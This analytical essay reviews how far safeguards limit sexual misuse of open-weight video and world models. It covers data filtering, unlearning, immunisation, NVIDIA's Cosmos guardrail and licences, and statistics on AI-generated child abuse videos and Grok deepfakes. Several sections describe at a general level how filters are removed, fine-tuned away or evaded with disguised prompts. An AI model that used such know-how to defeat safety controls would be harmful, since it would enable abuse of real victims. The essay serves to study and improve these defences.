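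That is a fair conclusion about the outcome, but the data on the ten families do not fit the wider claim well. Mochi 1, another open video generator, was released without mention of any of the five precautions, and it had 0.23% of the NSFW results on Reddit. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two sections prohibiting NCII, yet it had the highest share. If reported precautions determined use, one would expect roughly the reverse. The quality of the video, the hardware a model needs and the number of adapters volunteers have made for it may well matter more. Developers can also take precautions without reporting them, and the team acknowledges that it lacked the information to link particular choices to particular harms.

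The adapter that appeared within a day makes it even harder to judge Alibaba's filter. The original model may have been poor at sexual content, so that hobbyists needed the adapter. In that case the filter had some effect, but a volunteer undid it. Or the model may have been capable from the start, and the adapter only refined it. The usage counts don't show which is true, because they group original models with their derivatives. Stable Diffusion, an image model, allows a better test because its developer changed its filtering between generations.

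### Videos of child sexual abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British organisation that looks for child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its analysts found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) gives this as a rise of 26,362%, a figure many others have repeated.

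Two months later, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) gave a slightly higher count, 3,443 videos, and a rise of 26,385%. The three additional videos raised the percentage by 23 points because the starting number was so small. Analysts placed 65% of the videos in Category A, the most severe in British law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that were not AI-generated.

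Growth within 2025 was also slower than the annual comparison implies. The Internet Watch Foundation (2025) had counted 1,286 videos by the end of June, which leaves about 2,150 for the second half of the year.

The number of still images fell. AI-generated abuse material, counting both images and videos, rose by 14% in 2025, to 8,029 items, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). That implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them stills, and only about 4,600 stills in 2025. The organisation's analysts have the impression that people who used to make images switched to video, though it keeps no record of this. If they are right, part of the increase in videos replaced other abuse material, but the videos tend to be more severe.

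The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated still images in the first six months of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. This increase doesn't fit the idea that video is simply replacing still images. The figures leave out videos, so we can't tell from them whether the rise in video has continued.

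Reports from children have also risen. A British service that helps under-18s remove intimate images received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about pictures that the children believed were fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025. This category includes other kinds of digital editing besides AI, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026).

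The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives several possible explanations for the rise in videos, including where its analysts were looking and what the public reported to them. It adds that the wider availability of open video models "may also have contributed". The analysts are less guarded in their own observations on the same page, where they describe open video models as popular with offenders from the moment of release.

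*Harm without limits* goes further and calls open systems the "tool of choice" for offenders. Its evidence comes from dark-web forums, where analysts have seen members warn each other against hosted models such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear a company could log their activity and identify them. Some forums ban people who try to use hosted models. In December 2025, analysts found 202 models on offer on one forum, including some trained to reproduce the likeness of known victims.

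This is good evidence that a particular group of offenders prefers open weights, for a reason that would remain even if hosted models improved. But it does not link any number of videos to a particular model, so it is unknown how many of the 3,443 came from Wan. The Internet Watch Foundation avoids naming models where that might help offenders. Its *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026), for example, blacks out the model's name in a post it quotes. The analysts also see only part of what exists, because people can keep and exchange models and datasets privately.

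Rebecca Portnoff, a specialist in AI and child safety, puts the number of open models used for such material at more than 500, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier (Tangermann, 2026, *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*). The number of models is a weak measure of harm, because one popular model can account for more abuse than a hundred obscure ones. But it does suggest that even if someone could withdraw Wan, offenders would now have plenty of alternatives.

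### Grok and other hosted tools

Grok, a closed model, has produced sexual deepfakes on a large scale, which suggests that open weights are not the main condition for them. At the peak of the misuse that began in late December 2025, its image-editing feature produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. Kamachee and colleagues take this number from press coverage of an analysis by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted the images for one hour on 8 January 2026.

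This figure is not comparable to the 8,029 items that the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed in a whole year, because "sexualised" is a far broader category than criminal abuse of children. It also comes from a peak hour, so multiplying it by 24 would not give the total for a typical day. And these were still images, so they reveal little about Wan's particular contribution, which is video. The episode does show that a closed model with weak safeguards and a huge audience can cause sexual abuse on a large scale without anybody downloading its weights.

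In the usage study, done before that episode, the team also searched the same Reddit forums for Grok Imagine, a video generator whose operator deliberately permits sexual content. Grok accounted for 12.7% of the NSFW discussions and had a ratio of 0.58, compared with 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion.

Those last two values do not match the 2.54 and 1.90 in the study's main results. Both are smaller by the same factor, about 1.83, so the team probably divided raw result counts here instead of shares. Converted to the scale of the main results, Grok's ratio would be about 1.06. That would put Grok well below Wan, as the team claims, but about level with the ten open families combined.

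Hosted tools other than Grok have also been used to make sexual deepfakes. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* investigated AI videos in communities that share deepfakes. Most of the videos came from well-funded companies' mainstream tools and took hardly any skill to make. Others came from free software that was built on large technology companies' work and required more expertise. The usage study mainly compared open models with one another, so it cannot show what share of all sexual deepfakes comes from open weights. The investigation suggests that the share for video was less than half, at least at the time.

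The two routes also overlap. Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which open models end up inside "undressing" apps, and analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation have seen such apps begin to offer sexual video. A teenager can use one without installing a model or owning a graphics card, and may not know that it runs on open weights. Awkward software may therefore not keep casual users away from open models, because somebody else can do the setup and charge for it. But an app has an operator whom the police or a payment company can pursue.

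The case for keeping a video model closed depends on the offender. People who make child abuse material and fear being traced avoid hosted services, and open weights let them make it without a company's servers. People who make sexual images of a colleague or a celebrity have often used whatever is easiest, hosted or not. For them, the safeguards on a popular service probably matter more than whether its weights are public. Wan very likely gave both groups a better tool, but no one can work out from search results how many additional victims that meant.

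Because xAI hosts Grok, it kept the control that Alibaba gave up by publishing Wan 2.1's weights, but it made rather little use of it. NBC News, whose coverage Kamachee and colleagues cite, reported that Musk's social network X limited some sexual deepfakes after a public backlash, while Grok continued to make such images. According to Tangermann, abuse material from xAI's models was still a widespread problem in October 2026.

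## Stable Diffusion 2.0: safeguards inside the weights

Users can switch off any filter that runs alongside a published model, so a lasting safeguard has to be part of the weights. The developer can keep sexual material out of the training data or alter the trained model so that it no longer produces such material. The best available evidence on filtering training data comes from Stable Diffusion, a family of open image generators from Stability AI.

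We can learn something about video models from an image model because the two work in much the same way. Both learn to turn noise into pictures that match a caption and learn the look of faces and bodies from web data, and hobbyists adapt both with small files that they trade on the same sites. But we can't learn from image models what happens to knowledge of movement, which matters more for world models than for deepfakes.

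### Three generations of one model

Stability AI released its 1.x models between August and October 2022. It had trained them with little filtering on LAION-5B, a web collection in which researchers later found CSAM. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, the company reported that it had removed adult content using a filter made by LAION, the group behind the collection. SDXL followed in July 2023, and its technical report gives no details about sexual images in the training data.

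This is a natural experiment, because the factor of interest changed without anyone designing a test. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for models derived from each generation and counted those tagged NSFW. The last column below is their counts divided by their ratios.

| Generation | Adult content in training data | NSFW-tagged derivatives | Ratio of NSFW to other | Other derivatives (implied) |
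|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.x | Little filtering | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| SD 2.x | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | Not reported | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Finished images show the same pattern. Searches for three sexual terms returned a total of 128 results for SD 2.x, at least 179,345 for SD 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL. The two larger totals are minimums because the site displays at most 100,000 results per search.

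NSFW derivatives fell about 200-fold from SD 1.x to SD 2.x, and it is tempting to credit the filter with all of that. But ordinary derivatives fell about 80-fold. People built very little of any kind with SD 2.x. The change in the ratio shows how much further sexual use fell than ordinary use:

0.49 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.5

At the old ratio, 930 ordinary derivatives would have come with about 460 NSFW ones, but there were 186. That is roughly 60% fewer than expected from the general loss of interest alone, which is a substantial effect but far smaller than 200-fold.

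The filter may also have caused some of the general loss of interest. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who says that people abandoned 2.0 because it could not generate NSFW content. If those people also made landscapes and wrote guides, their departure would have reduced both columns. Another user complains that 2.0 was poor at celebrities and artists' styles too, which a nudity filter does not obviously explain. Stability AI had announced several other big changes in the same release. Kamachee and colleagues accept that a different architecture or the community's preferences may have contributed, and the counts don't show how much each cause mattered.

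Users could also go back to the 1.x models, which were still on people's hard drives, so anyone who disliked 2.0 had no need to retrain it. People therefore made the 186 derivatives while an easier option was available, and they might have made many more if 2.0 had been the only image generator. The marginal risk of 2.0 was probably very low, which is to its developer's credit, but releasing it could not reduce the abuse that people were already committing with 1.x.

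SDXL adds less to the comparison than it seems to, so the experiment depends on two generations of the model. Kamachee and colleagues infer that Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual content, which is plausible given how people used SDXL. But if that usage is the evidence for what was in the training data, it can't also be evidence that the training data caused the usage.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 also suggests why few developers would want to repeat its approach. Civitai has about 113,000 derivatives of SD 1.x and about 1,100 of SD 2.x. A company that wants others to build on its model would notice that difference, whatever its cause.

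### What a filter misses

A data filter is usually a classifier, a smaller network that gives each image a score, say from 0 (certainly harmless) to 1 (certainly sexual). The developer chooses a threshold and discards every image that scores above it.

Suppose a collection holds a billion images, 30 million of them sexual (all the figures in this example are invented). With the threshold at 0.9, the filter might catch 80% of the sexual images, leaving 6 million, and discard a million harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.1, it might catch 98%, leaving 600,000, but it would also discard 50 million harmless images, such as beach holidays, statues and medical photographs. No threshold avoids both kinds of error, and in a collection this large even a small error rate leaves many sexual images for the model to learn from.

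Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, measured how well such detectors work. They studied a different filter from Stability AI's, one that removes pictures of children so that a model cannot combine the concept of a child with sexual content. The best of more than 20 automated methods detected 94% of the children. In a collection of billions of images, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of pictures.

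The team then trained image models from scratch on filtered data. For legal and ethical reasons, it tested them on a harmless stand-in task, producing a picture of a child wearing glasses. Filtering made this harder, but at most 12 attempts were enough to succeed with high probability. The children did look at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining difficulty, and it could restore the missing concept even when the filter was perfect. The team concludes that current child filters give limited protection to closed models and none to open ones.

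The filter also made the models worse at generating playgrounds and less likely to show a young woman when prompted for a "woman" or a "mother".

A cruder filter can be more dependable. Creţu and colleagues mention GLIDE, an earlier image model whose developers removed every picture of a person from its training data and then could not get it to produce people. A film-maker would have no use for such a model, but a team simulating a robot arm, as in *RoboAlign-R1*, would lose very little from the same filtering.

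The finding of "no protection" and the Stable Diffusion counts can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Creţu and colleagues examined what someone willing to retrain a model can achieve, while Kamachee and colleagues counted what a large community actually did. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. That protects against casual users only until someone does the fine-tuning and shares the result.

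This may be why Wan's filter seems to have achieved so little. Alibaba published neither the filter's threshold nor its error rate. A lenient threshold would explain the outcome, and so would an ordinary error rate, which would let through many sexual images and videos among billions. Users also had more reason to repair Wan than Stable Diffusion 2.0. Hobbyists could keep using Stable Diffusion 1.x instead of repairing 2.0. Wan was better than HunyuanVideo, so adding what it could not generate was worth someone's effort. If that mattered, a filter as strict as Stability AI's might have delayed the sexual adapters for Wan without preventing them. Outsiders cannot test this because Alibaba has not published a version trained without the filter.

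Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover a mistake in its filter until the end of a long training run, and that fixing it can mean training the model again from the beginning.

### Changing the model after training

Unlearning is cheaper than retraining. The developer takes a finished model and adjusts it so that it stops producing some concept. *CleanVideo* (2026) states the goal as two conditions. Let u be the network's output, as in the account of Wan's training, θ the original weights and θ′ the adjusted ones:

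u(x_t, c\*, t; θ′) ≈ u(x_t, c_s, t; θ)

u(x_t, c, t; θ′) ≈ u(x_t, c, t; θ)

Here c\* is a caption that includes the unwanted concept, c_s is the same caption with a harmless substitute, and c is any unrelated caption. When prompted for a naked figure, the adjusted model should generate what the original would for a clothed one. Its output for unrelated prompts, such as a mountain, should stay the same as the original's.

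A model can meet both conditions while its weights still encode the concept, because the conditions concern only what the model produces in response to a caption. In *PROBE*, Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026) tested three erasure strategies on three video architectures and found that every one left a measurable ability to produce the erased concept. Sometimes the concept was missing at the start of a video and returned in later frames, so a test that checks frames one at a time would miss it. *FADE* (2026) illustrates the same fault with a parachute and a springer spaniel that reappear partway through a clip.

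Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *EraseAnything++* that methods developed for older models often fail on the architectures now common in image and video generation. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) found, in tests that included Wan 2.2, that an established method that changes the weights often reduced image quality when it removed an object. Both papers present a rival method, which gave the researchers a reason to look for weaknesses in earlier ones, but the PROBE results point to the same conclusion.

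A more awkward problem for open releases is that some of the most effective methods for video leave the weights unchanged and correct the model's output during generation. Liu and Zhang (2026) built one such method in *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* and tested it on a small Wan 2.1 model with 20 actions, such as kicking, stabbing and shooting. A separate network scored how clearly each action appeared. Their method lowered the score by 1.24 on average, compared with 0.50 for the best method that edits weights. A company can run such a correction on its own servers, but users of an open release can leave it out.

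Tamper-resistant training, also called immunisation, is a more ambitious approach that aims to produce weights that make later harmful fine-tuning slow or ineffective. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for Stable Diffusion 1.5 that alternates between two tasks. The first is ordinary training on safe images, to preserve the model's normal abilities. The second makes the model worse at generating the unwanted images and scrambles its internal response to them, so that later training has less to build on.

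The team then fine-tuned the protected model on explicit images and examined it after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps (each step adjusts the weights once). The model still produced noise or failed pictures when asked for explicit content, but it could learn harmless subjects. Kamachee and colleagues cite this result as resistance to up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning.

That is encouraging, but 2,500 steps was the longest run, so the experiment does not show when the protection would fail. It used only 40 explicit images, split between the defence and the simulated attack. In a similar test with Van Gogh's style, the protection was complete only until about step 600. After that, the model began to reproduce individual training pictures, although it did not regain the ability to paint new subjects in that style. The team says that future techniques might defeat the method.

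Such results may also generalise poorly. Li, Wang and colleagues tested four other immunisation methods in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) and found their protection unreliable when conditions differed from those the defender had prepared for. It is unknown whether GIFT would do better, or whether it would work on a video model many times larger than Stable Diffusion. For now, a developer could reasonably use unlearning or immunisation to discourage casual misuse, but not to justify publishing a model that would be unacceptable to publish without it.

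### What ten developers report

Kamachee and colleagues looked for these precautions in the documents of the ten open video model families from their usage study. They also wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply, from the CogVideoX team.

| Precaution | Families for which developers mention it | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material from training data | Wan 2.x, CogVideoX | One sentence for Wan; an unspecified procedure, by email, for CogVideoX |
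| Suppressing the ability after training | None | – |
| Testing for sexual content | Cosmos, CogVideoX | A passage on red-teaming for Cosmos; an unspecified procedure, by email, for CogVideoX |
| Testing after harmful fine-tuning | None | – |
| Releasing the model in stages | None | – |
| Prohibiting NCII in the licence | Stable Video Diffusion, Stable Virtual Camera, AnimateDiff-Lightning, HunyuanVideo, Cosmos | From one sentence to two sections |

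LTX-Video, SeedVR2 and Mochi 1 are not in the table. The most common precaution is a prohibition in the licence, and it is the only one that does not change what the published file can do.

Some of the gaps may exist because the survey covered documents in English and some of the companies work mainly in other languages. A company may also withhold details of its safeguards because publishing them invites criticism that a less open competitor avoids. Even so, outsiders have only one sentence from Alibaba and one email from which to judge whether filtering works on video models.

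The most serious gap is the lack of tests after fine-tuning. A developer that only prompts its finished model learns how the model behaves as released. People who want sexual deepfakes will mostly use altered versions, so the useful measure is how much work it takes to make such a version. A developer could test this before publication, while it can still improve the filter or hold the model back, and Kamachee and colleagues note that some AI developers already do. The results would also let outsiders compare models whose developers report the same precaution but apply it with very different care.

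### Movement cannot be filtered out

Sexual content is a good candidate for filtering because most people who build on world models don't need it. A robot can learn to stack plates from footage without nudity, but it does need to see objects fall, slide or collide.

Suppose a developer worried about weapons wanted to keep its model from learning how projectiles move. It would have to delete videos of gunfire and artillery from the training data, along with videos of thrown balls, jets of water and tossed keys, which also follow curved paths under gravity. This would make the model slightly less useful to an army, but a robot that has to catch something could not use it at all.

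Liu and Zhang's experiments on Wan 2.1 show this overlap inside a network. In one, they cancelled the part of the caption that named an action. This clearly weakened pushing, biting and kicking, had less effect on slapping and headbutting, and did not weaken punching. In another, they disturbed the signal that encodes each frame's position in time. The videos became almost still, losing the movement of the camera and the surroundings along with the action.

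The team also tried to erase six actions by editing the weights. The penalty minimised in training fell by about 97%, which suggested success, but only three of the six actions became weaker on the team's score. Better editing may improve on this, and results from two places in one network are not enough to prove that no finer separation exists.

But even a perfect edit of this kind would only break the connection between a word and a movement. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as computer hacking is to the defence against it. Separating the two is even harder in physical prediction, because harmful and useful actions can require exactly the same calculation. A world action model predicts the consequences of motor commands, and the command that swings a humanoid robot's leg forward is the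 same whether a person or a football is in front of it.

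## Cosmos: filters around the model and a licence that changed

NVIDIA makes its Cosmos world models for developers of robots, self-driving cars and factory systems, and it publishes the weights. When it released the first models in January 2025, it relied on filters that run beside the model and on a licence that ended users' rights if they bypassed those filters. The newest generation, Cosmos 3, still comes with the filters, but NVIDIA has dropped the old licence for the model itself.

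### From the first Cosmos to Cosmos 3

*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), NVIDIA's first technical report on Cosmos, presents two families of video models. One turns noise into video, as Wan does. The other generates a video in pieces, predicting each from the ones before it. Both can continue a scene from existing footage and a text prompt.

NVIDIA collected about 20 million hours of video, some of it proprietary and some from the public internet, and cut roughly 100 million clips from it for the main training. It wanted clips that show things moving. The largest categories were nature (20%), hands and handled objects (16%), movement through spaces (16%), driving (11%) and people in motion (10%). NVIDIA published the weights, along with the networks that compress the video, and expected other teams to fine-tune the models for their own machines.

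It gave three examples of such fine-tuning: a scene in which the user steers the camera, a robot handling objects, and a road filmed by several cameras on a car. One version of the driving model follows a route the user sets. The camera's path in the generated videos differed from that route by 20.2 centimetres. The same measurement on real footage gave 13.5 centimetres, so much of the error probably came from the measuring method. NVIDIA also listed more ambitious uses, such as testing a robot's control software in a simulated world, but had no results for them yet.

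Over the following year NVIDIA developed three separate lines, which it describes in its *LLM Info* (2026), a product summary for AI systems. Cosmos Predict generates video of what might happen next. Cosmos Transfer turns outlines, depth maps and similar inputs into realistic footage. Cosmos Reason gives text answers to questions about a video. Other teams also built on these models, for example to make the robot simulator DreamDojo.

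Cosmos 3, released on 31 May 2026, combines the three. One half of the network interprets text, images and video, and the other half generates video, sound and robot movements. Users who only want answers in text can run the first half alone. The model came out in two sizes, with 16 and 64 billion parameters. NVIDIA later added a 4-billion-parameter version for smaller computers and some faster variants, including *Cosmos3 Super Image2Video 4Step* (2026), dated 20 July. In the technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA says it is publishing code, weights and benchmarks to speed up research on general-purpose machines that can act in the physical world.

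NVIDIA's model card, *Cosmos 3* (2026), is the data sheet that accompanies the weights. It lists 767 million images, 348 million videos, 139 million audio samples and 8 million action samples used to train the model's generating half. YouTube supplied 340 million of the videos, if the card's two lists count videos the same way.

On its open-source page, NVIDIA claims to have published the weights, data, training recipe and evaluations of Cosmos 3, and it calls a model that outsiders cannot reproduce "just a licensed black box". However, the model card also lists about 8 million samples from private datasets, so an outsider could repeat the recipe but not the exact training run.

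### Four filters

NVIDIA calls its filters Cosmos Guardrail. Two of them examine the prompt before the model runs, and the other two examine the finished video.

The guardrail begins with a keyword search. It reduces each word of the prompt to its dictionary form, so that it also catches plurals, and rejects the whole prompt if any word is on NVIDIA's blocklist. This is fast but crude. It would probably miss "A man wearing only socks", one of NVIDIA's examples of a blocked prompt, because none of those words is likely to be on a list of obscenities.

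Catching such a prompt requires a filter that can interpret the sentence. For the first Cosmos, NVIDIA used Aegis, a language model it had trained to sort prompts into categories of harm. The guardrail blocks prompts about violence, sex, weapons, child sexual abuse, harassment and several other subjects. NVIDIA chose the stricter of Aegis's two versions.

Once the model has generated a video, a classifier labels every frame as safe or unsafe, and a single unsafe frame is enough to block the whole video. This makes it hard for a short sexual scene to slip through, but it also multiplies false alarms. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000 (an invented rate). A standard Cosmos 3 clip has 189 frames, and if the errors were independent, the chance of blocking a harmless clip would be

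1 − 0.999¹⁸⁹ ≈ 17%

The true chance would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and the classifier tends to get them right or wrong together. Even so, the classifier has to be very accurate on single frames for the guardrail to be tolerable. NVIDIA says it balanced the training data to keep both kinds of error down, but does not give an error rate.

The last filter detects faces and pixelates any larger than 20 by 20 pixels. That is less than 3% of the height of a 720-pixel-high frame, so the filter covers nearly every face that a viewer could recognise. Of the four filters, it would do the most to hinder sexual deepfakes, which depend on people recognising the victim. Most robot developers lose very little, since tasks such as stacking plates don't require seeing people's expressions. Carmakers may lose more, because a pedestrian looking at the car behaves differently from one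 looking at a phone.

NVIDIA had a red team attack the system with ordinary and deliberately deceptive prompts. By the first report, the team had tested more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos. Trained annotators scored each video from 1 to 5 on several kinds of harm and marked where the unsafe part began and ended. The team also tested each filter separately.

NVIDIA's later page *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* divides this work into four kinds of test. The red team tried plainly unsafe prompts and disguised ones. It also checked whether the program that expands short prompts added anything unsafe, and looked for harmless prompts that produce unsafe videos, which NVIDIA considers the hardest kind to test.

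Ten thousand tests is a serious effort, and more than the other developers in the usage study reported. But the first report does not give the share of harmful prompts that the guardrail stopped, or separate what the model can produce from what the filters let through. For an open release, what the model can produce matters more, because users can run the model without the filters.

### Why the filters bind only those who keep them

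The guardrail is a separate program, so anyone who runs Cosmos on their own computer can leave it out. NVIDIA's instructions for the project, *Cosmos*, describe a setting that turns it off.

NVIDIA acknowledges that after a download it has "less visibility into how or where Cosmos is deployed" and therefore fewer chances to enforce its policies. It also offers Cosmos models on its own servers, where it can verify accounts and have staff review suspicious cases. It leaves watermarking to people who run the model themselves, but encourages them to do it.

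On Hugging Face, the card for the 64-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 lists 135,135 downloads in a month, while the card for NVIDIA's guardrail, *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, lists 474. This gap doesn't establish that hardly anyone keeps the filters, because people who use only the half of Cosmos 3 that answers in text don't need the guardrail, a team can download it once and use it with several models, and automated systems may fetch the same model repeatedly. However, users must share contact details with NVIDIA to get the guardrail, which is a small extra obstacle to choosing the safer option.

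The filters are still useful to people who want them. A company that generates thousands of warehouse scenes does not want gore in any of them, and the first report presents the guardrail partly as protection for developers.

Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of filtering sexual material from the training data of the earlier Cosmos models, but NVIDIA describes several such steps for Cosmos 3. It compared its data with databases of known CSAM and NCII, ran classifiers for explicit sexual content, searched text for suspicious phrases and had people check some of the datasets. This is an improvement, at least in disclosure, and switching off the guardrail would not undo the filtering. NVIDIA does not publish the classifiers' thresholds or error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the filtering was, as with Wan. NVIDIA also acknowledges that some harmful material may remain.

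### The bypass clause

NVIDIA released the first Cosmos under its own Open Model License. The licence let people use the model commercially, change it and pass it on, and NVIDIA claimed no ownership of the videos they made. Users had to follow NVIDIA's ethics terms and display "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on a related website or in the documentation. The licence also included a guardrail clause, which NVIDIA later softened.

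| Date | Terms | What happens to a user who bypasses a guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2025 | NVIDIA Open Model License | The user's rights end automatically |
| 28 April 2025 | Same licence, new version | The user's rights end automatically |
| 24 October 2025 | Same licence, new version | The user's rights end automatically, unless a similar guardrail takes its place |
| 28 May 2026 | NVIDIA announces OpenMDW-1.1 for future Cosmos releases | The Linux Foundation describes no such penalty |

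The January text covers anyone who bypasses, disables or weakens a safety guardrail, and NVIDIA's 28 April version keeps that wording. Under the October version, the user's rights end only if the user removes the guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case" (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA must therefore have added this condition between late April and late October 2025.

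The difference matters to a carmaker that wants to see pedestrians' faces. Under the January text, it lost its rights to Cosmos as soon as it turned off the pixelation, even if its own staff checked every video. Under the October text, it could replace NVIDIA's filter with its own. The licence does not define "substantially similar" or specify who decides what qualifies. A carmaker could argue that restricting access to the videos serves the same purpose as blurring the faces, but a court might not agree.

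The third change went much further. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, announced on 28 May that NVIDIA would adopt the foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence for future releases of Cosmos and three other model families. Three days later NVIDIA released Cosmos 3.

White (2025), a manager at the Linux Foundation, writes in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* that version 1.0 of OpenMDW lets people use, change and distribute everything in a release for any purpose, as long as they keep the licence text and the original notices. The Linux Foundation presents version 1.1 as an update that is also permissive.

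### Which terms apply to Cosmos 3

NVIDIA's website could easily lead a developer to believe that the strict clause still applies. The *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* page, where people can try part of Cosmos 3 online, lists all Cosmos models under the Open Model License and repeats the original clause.

That page is almost certainly out of date. NVIDIA uses the same text on the page for an older model, *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b*, and the text describes the 20 million hours of video used to train the first Cosmos. It also omits the exception that NVIDIA added in October 2025. The instructions, the model card, the licence list on the open-source page and the August 2026 summary all give OpenMDW-1.1 as the licence for Cosmos 3. The model card is the strongest evidence because it accompanies the weights.

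The guardrail is a separate download with separate terms. NVIDIA's instructions send users of Cosmos 3 to the *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail* files, which are still under the January 2025 licence, including the strict clause. Read literally, these terms mean that someone who disables the guardrail loses the right to use it but keeps the right to use Cosmos 3. For older Cosmos models, NVIDIA tells users to check the licence on each model's card.

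NVIDIA's pages also differ on what the guardrail contains. *Cosmos Guardrail*, a card in NVIDIA's software catalogue, lists four parts, including Aegis. The Hugging Face card lists three and leaves out Aegis. According to the August 2026 summary, the most recent of these sources, Cosmos 3 comes with the keyword list, a different prompt classifier called Qwen3Guard, the video classifier and the face filter, all on by default.

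The model card and the instructions also appear to contradict each other about faces. The card warns that the model "will not blur" people who appear in a user's input, while the instructions describe a guardrail that blurs faces. Both are probably correct, with the card describing the model alone and the instructions describing the model with its filters. The card also makes users responsible for adding guardrails before using the model. Under the old licence, users could lose their rights if they went without one, but for Cosmos 3 adding one is only advised.

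### What the old clause could achieve

NVIDIA could act on the bypass clause only if it learned of a breach. None of the licence's three versions requires users to report what they do with the model or lets NVIDIA inspect their computers. In a passage about Stable Diffusion, Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for open-weight models "effectively unenforceable".

That is a fair description of an anonymous person with a graphics card, but it is less true of a business. A carmaker's lawyers read licences, and so might an investor in a company that sells an "undressing" app. If such a company built its product on Cosmos and removed the filters, NVIDIA could argue in court that the company no longer had any right to the model. The clause therefore put most pressure on identifiable companies, many of which had legitimate reasons to change a filter.

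The case for permissive terms is mainly about these companies. White argues that custom licences for AI models create "legal ambiguity, and a significant barrier to collaboration". A robotics start-up might combine a world model, a speech model and a dataset from three suppliers. If each has its own conditions, the start-up has to check each set and make sure they don't conflict. White promises a licence with "no field-of-use restrictions", as simple to adopt as the standard licences for open-source software.

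In the Linux Foundation's announcement, chief executive Jim Zemlin predicted that organisations would have "greater confidence to build, contribute, and deploy AI systems in the open". Kari Briski, NVIDIA's vice president of generative AI, called the licence "a simpler, more consistent standard for open models at scale". Neither addressed the bypass clause that the new licence would replace.

The argument from simplicity is good as far as it goes, because small firms have less money to spend on lawyers. But White does not discuss deepfakes or the people they depict. The misuse he does discuss is patent litigation, and OpenMDW ends the licence of anyone who starts a patent suit over the model. So the people behind OpenMDW evidently think the threat of losing a licence can influence companies. They use that threat to protect developers from lawsuits, and NVIDIA's old licence also used it to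 protect the public from unfiltered models.

Dropping the clause probably makes little practical difference. Making sexual images of children is already a crime in many countries, and NVIDIA's terms would hardly have deterred someone willing to commit it. The loss is greater for conduct that the law does not clearly cover, because a licence may be the only rule that applies.

### Why so little sign of misuse?

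In the 2025 usage study, Cosmos had a far smaller share of NSFW results than of other results on Reddit, but the two shares were close on Civitai. Among Reddit search results for the ten model families, Cosmos accounted for 0.08% of the NSFW results and 6.02% of the others. On Civitai and the archive of its content, it accounted for 3.04% of the NSFW results and 3.68% of the others, a ratio of 0.83.

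The Reddit percentages are precise enough to work out the underlying counts. All ten families' shares fit totals of 1,325 results in the NSFW forums and 2,426 in the ordinary ones, which would give Cosmos one and 146 respectively.

The team searched for model names, and "Cosmos", unlike "HunyuanVideo", is also a common word. A search for it in a forum about AI art may well find pictures of galaxies. Some of the 146 ordinary results could therefore be unrelated to NVIDIA, which would make the ratio on Reddit look lower than it should. False matches can't explain why there was only one NSFW result, since they only add to a count. On Civitai, the word might match a starry background or a character called Cosmos, in either column. Someone would have to open the files to find out how many come from NVIDIA's model.

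The evidence suggests that people rarely used the earlier Cosmos models for sexual content, though there is some doubt about Civitai. The guardrail is one of several possible reasons, and it probably discouraged a few casual users. But a removable filter does not stop a community that wants the unfiltered model. Stable Diffusion 1.0 also came with a removable filter, and users removed it on a large scale.

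Hardware is not a convincing explanation for the earlier models either. Some of the first had 7 billion parameters, half as many as the larger version of Wan, and NVIDIA later published one with 2 billion. Hardware may matter more for Cosmos 3, whose 64-billion-parameter version takes about three minutes to produce a video on two H200 data-centre processors.

The training data is a more plausible reason. NVIDIA selected footage of roads, hands, landscapes and moving cameras, with only a tenth of the clips devoted to human activity. A model trained on this would presumably need more fine-tuning than Wan to produce convincing sexual video, which would be consistent with what happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0. However, NVIDIA chose the footage to teach physics, and the 2025 report does not describe the selection as a safeguard.

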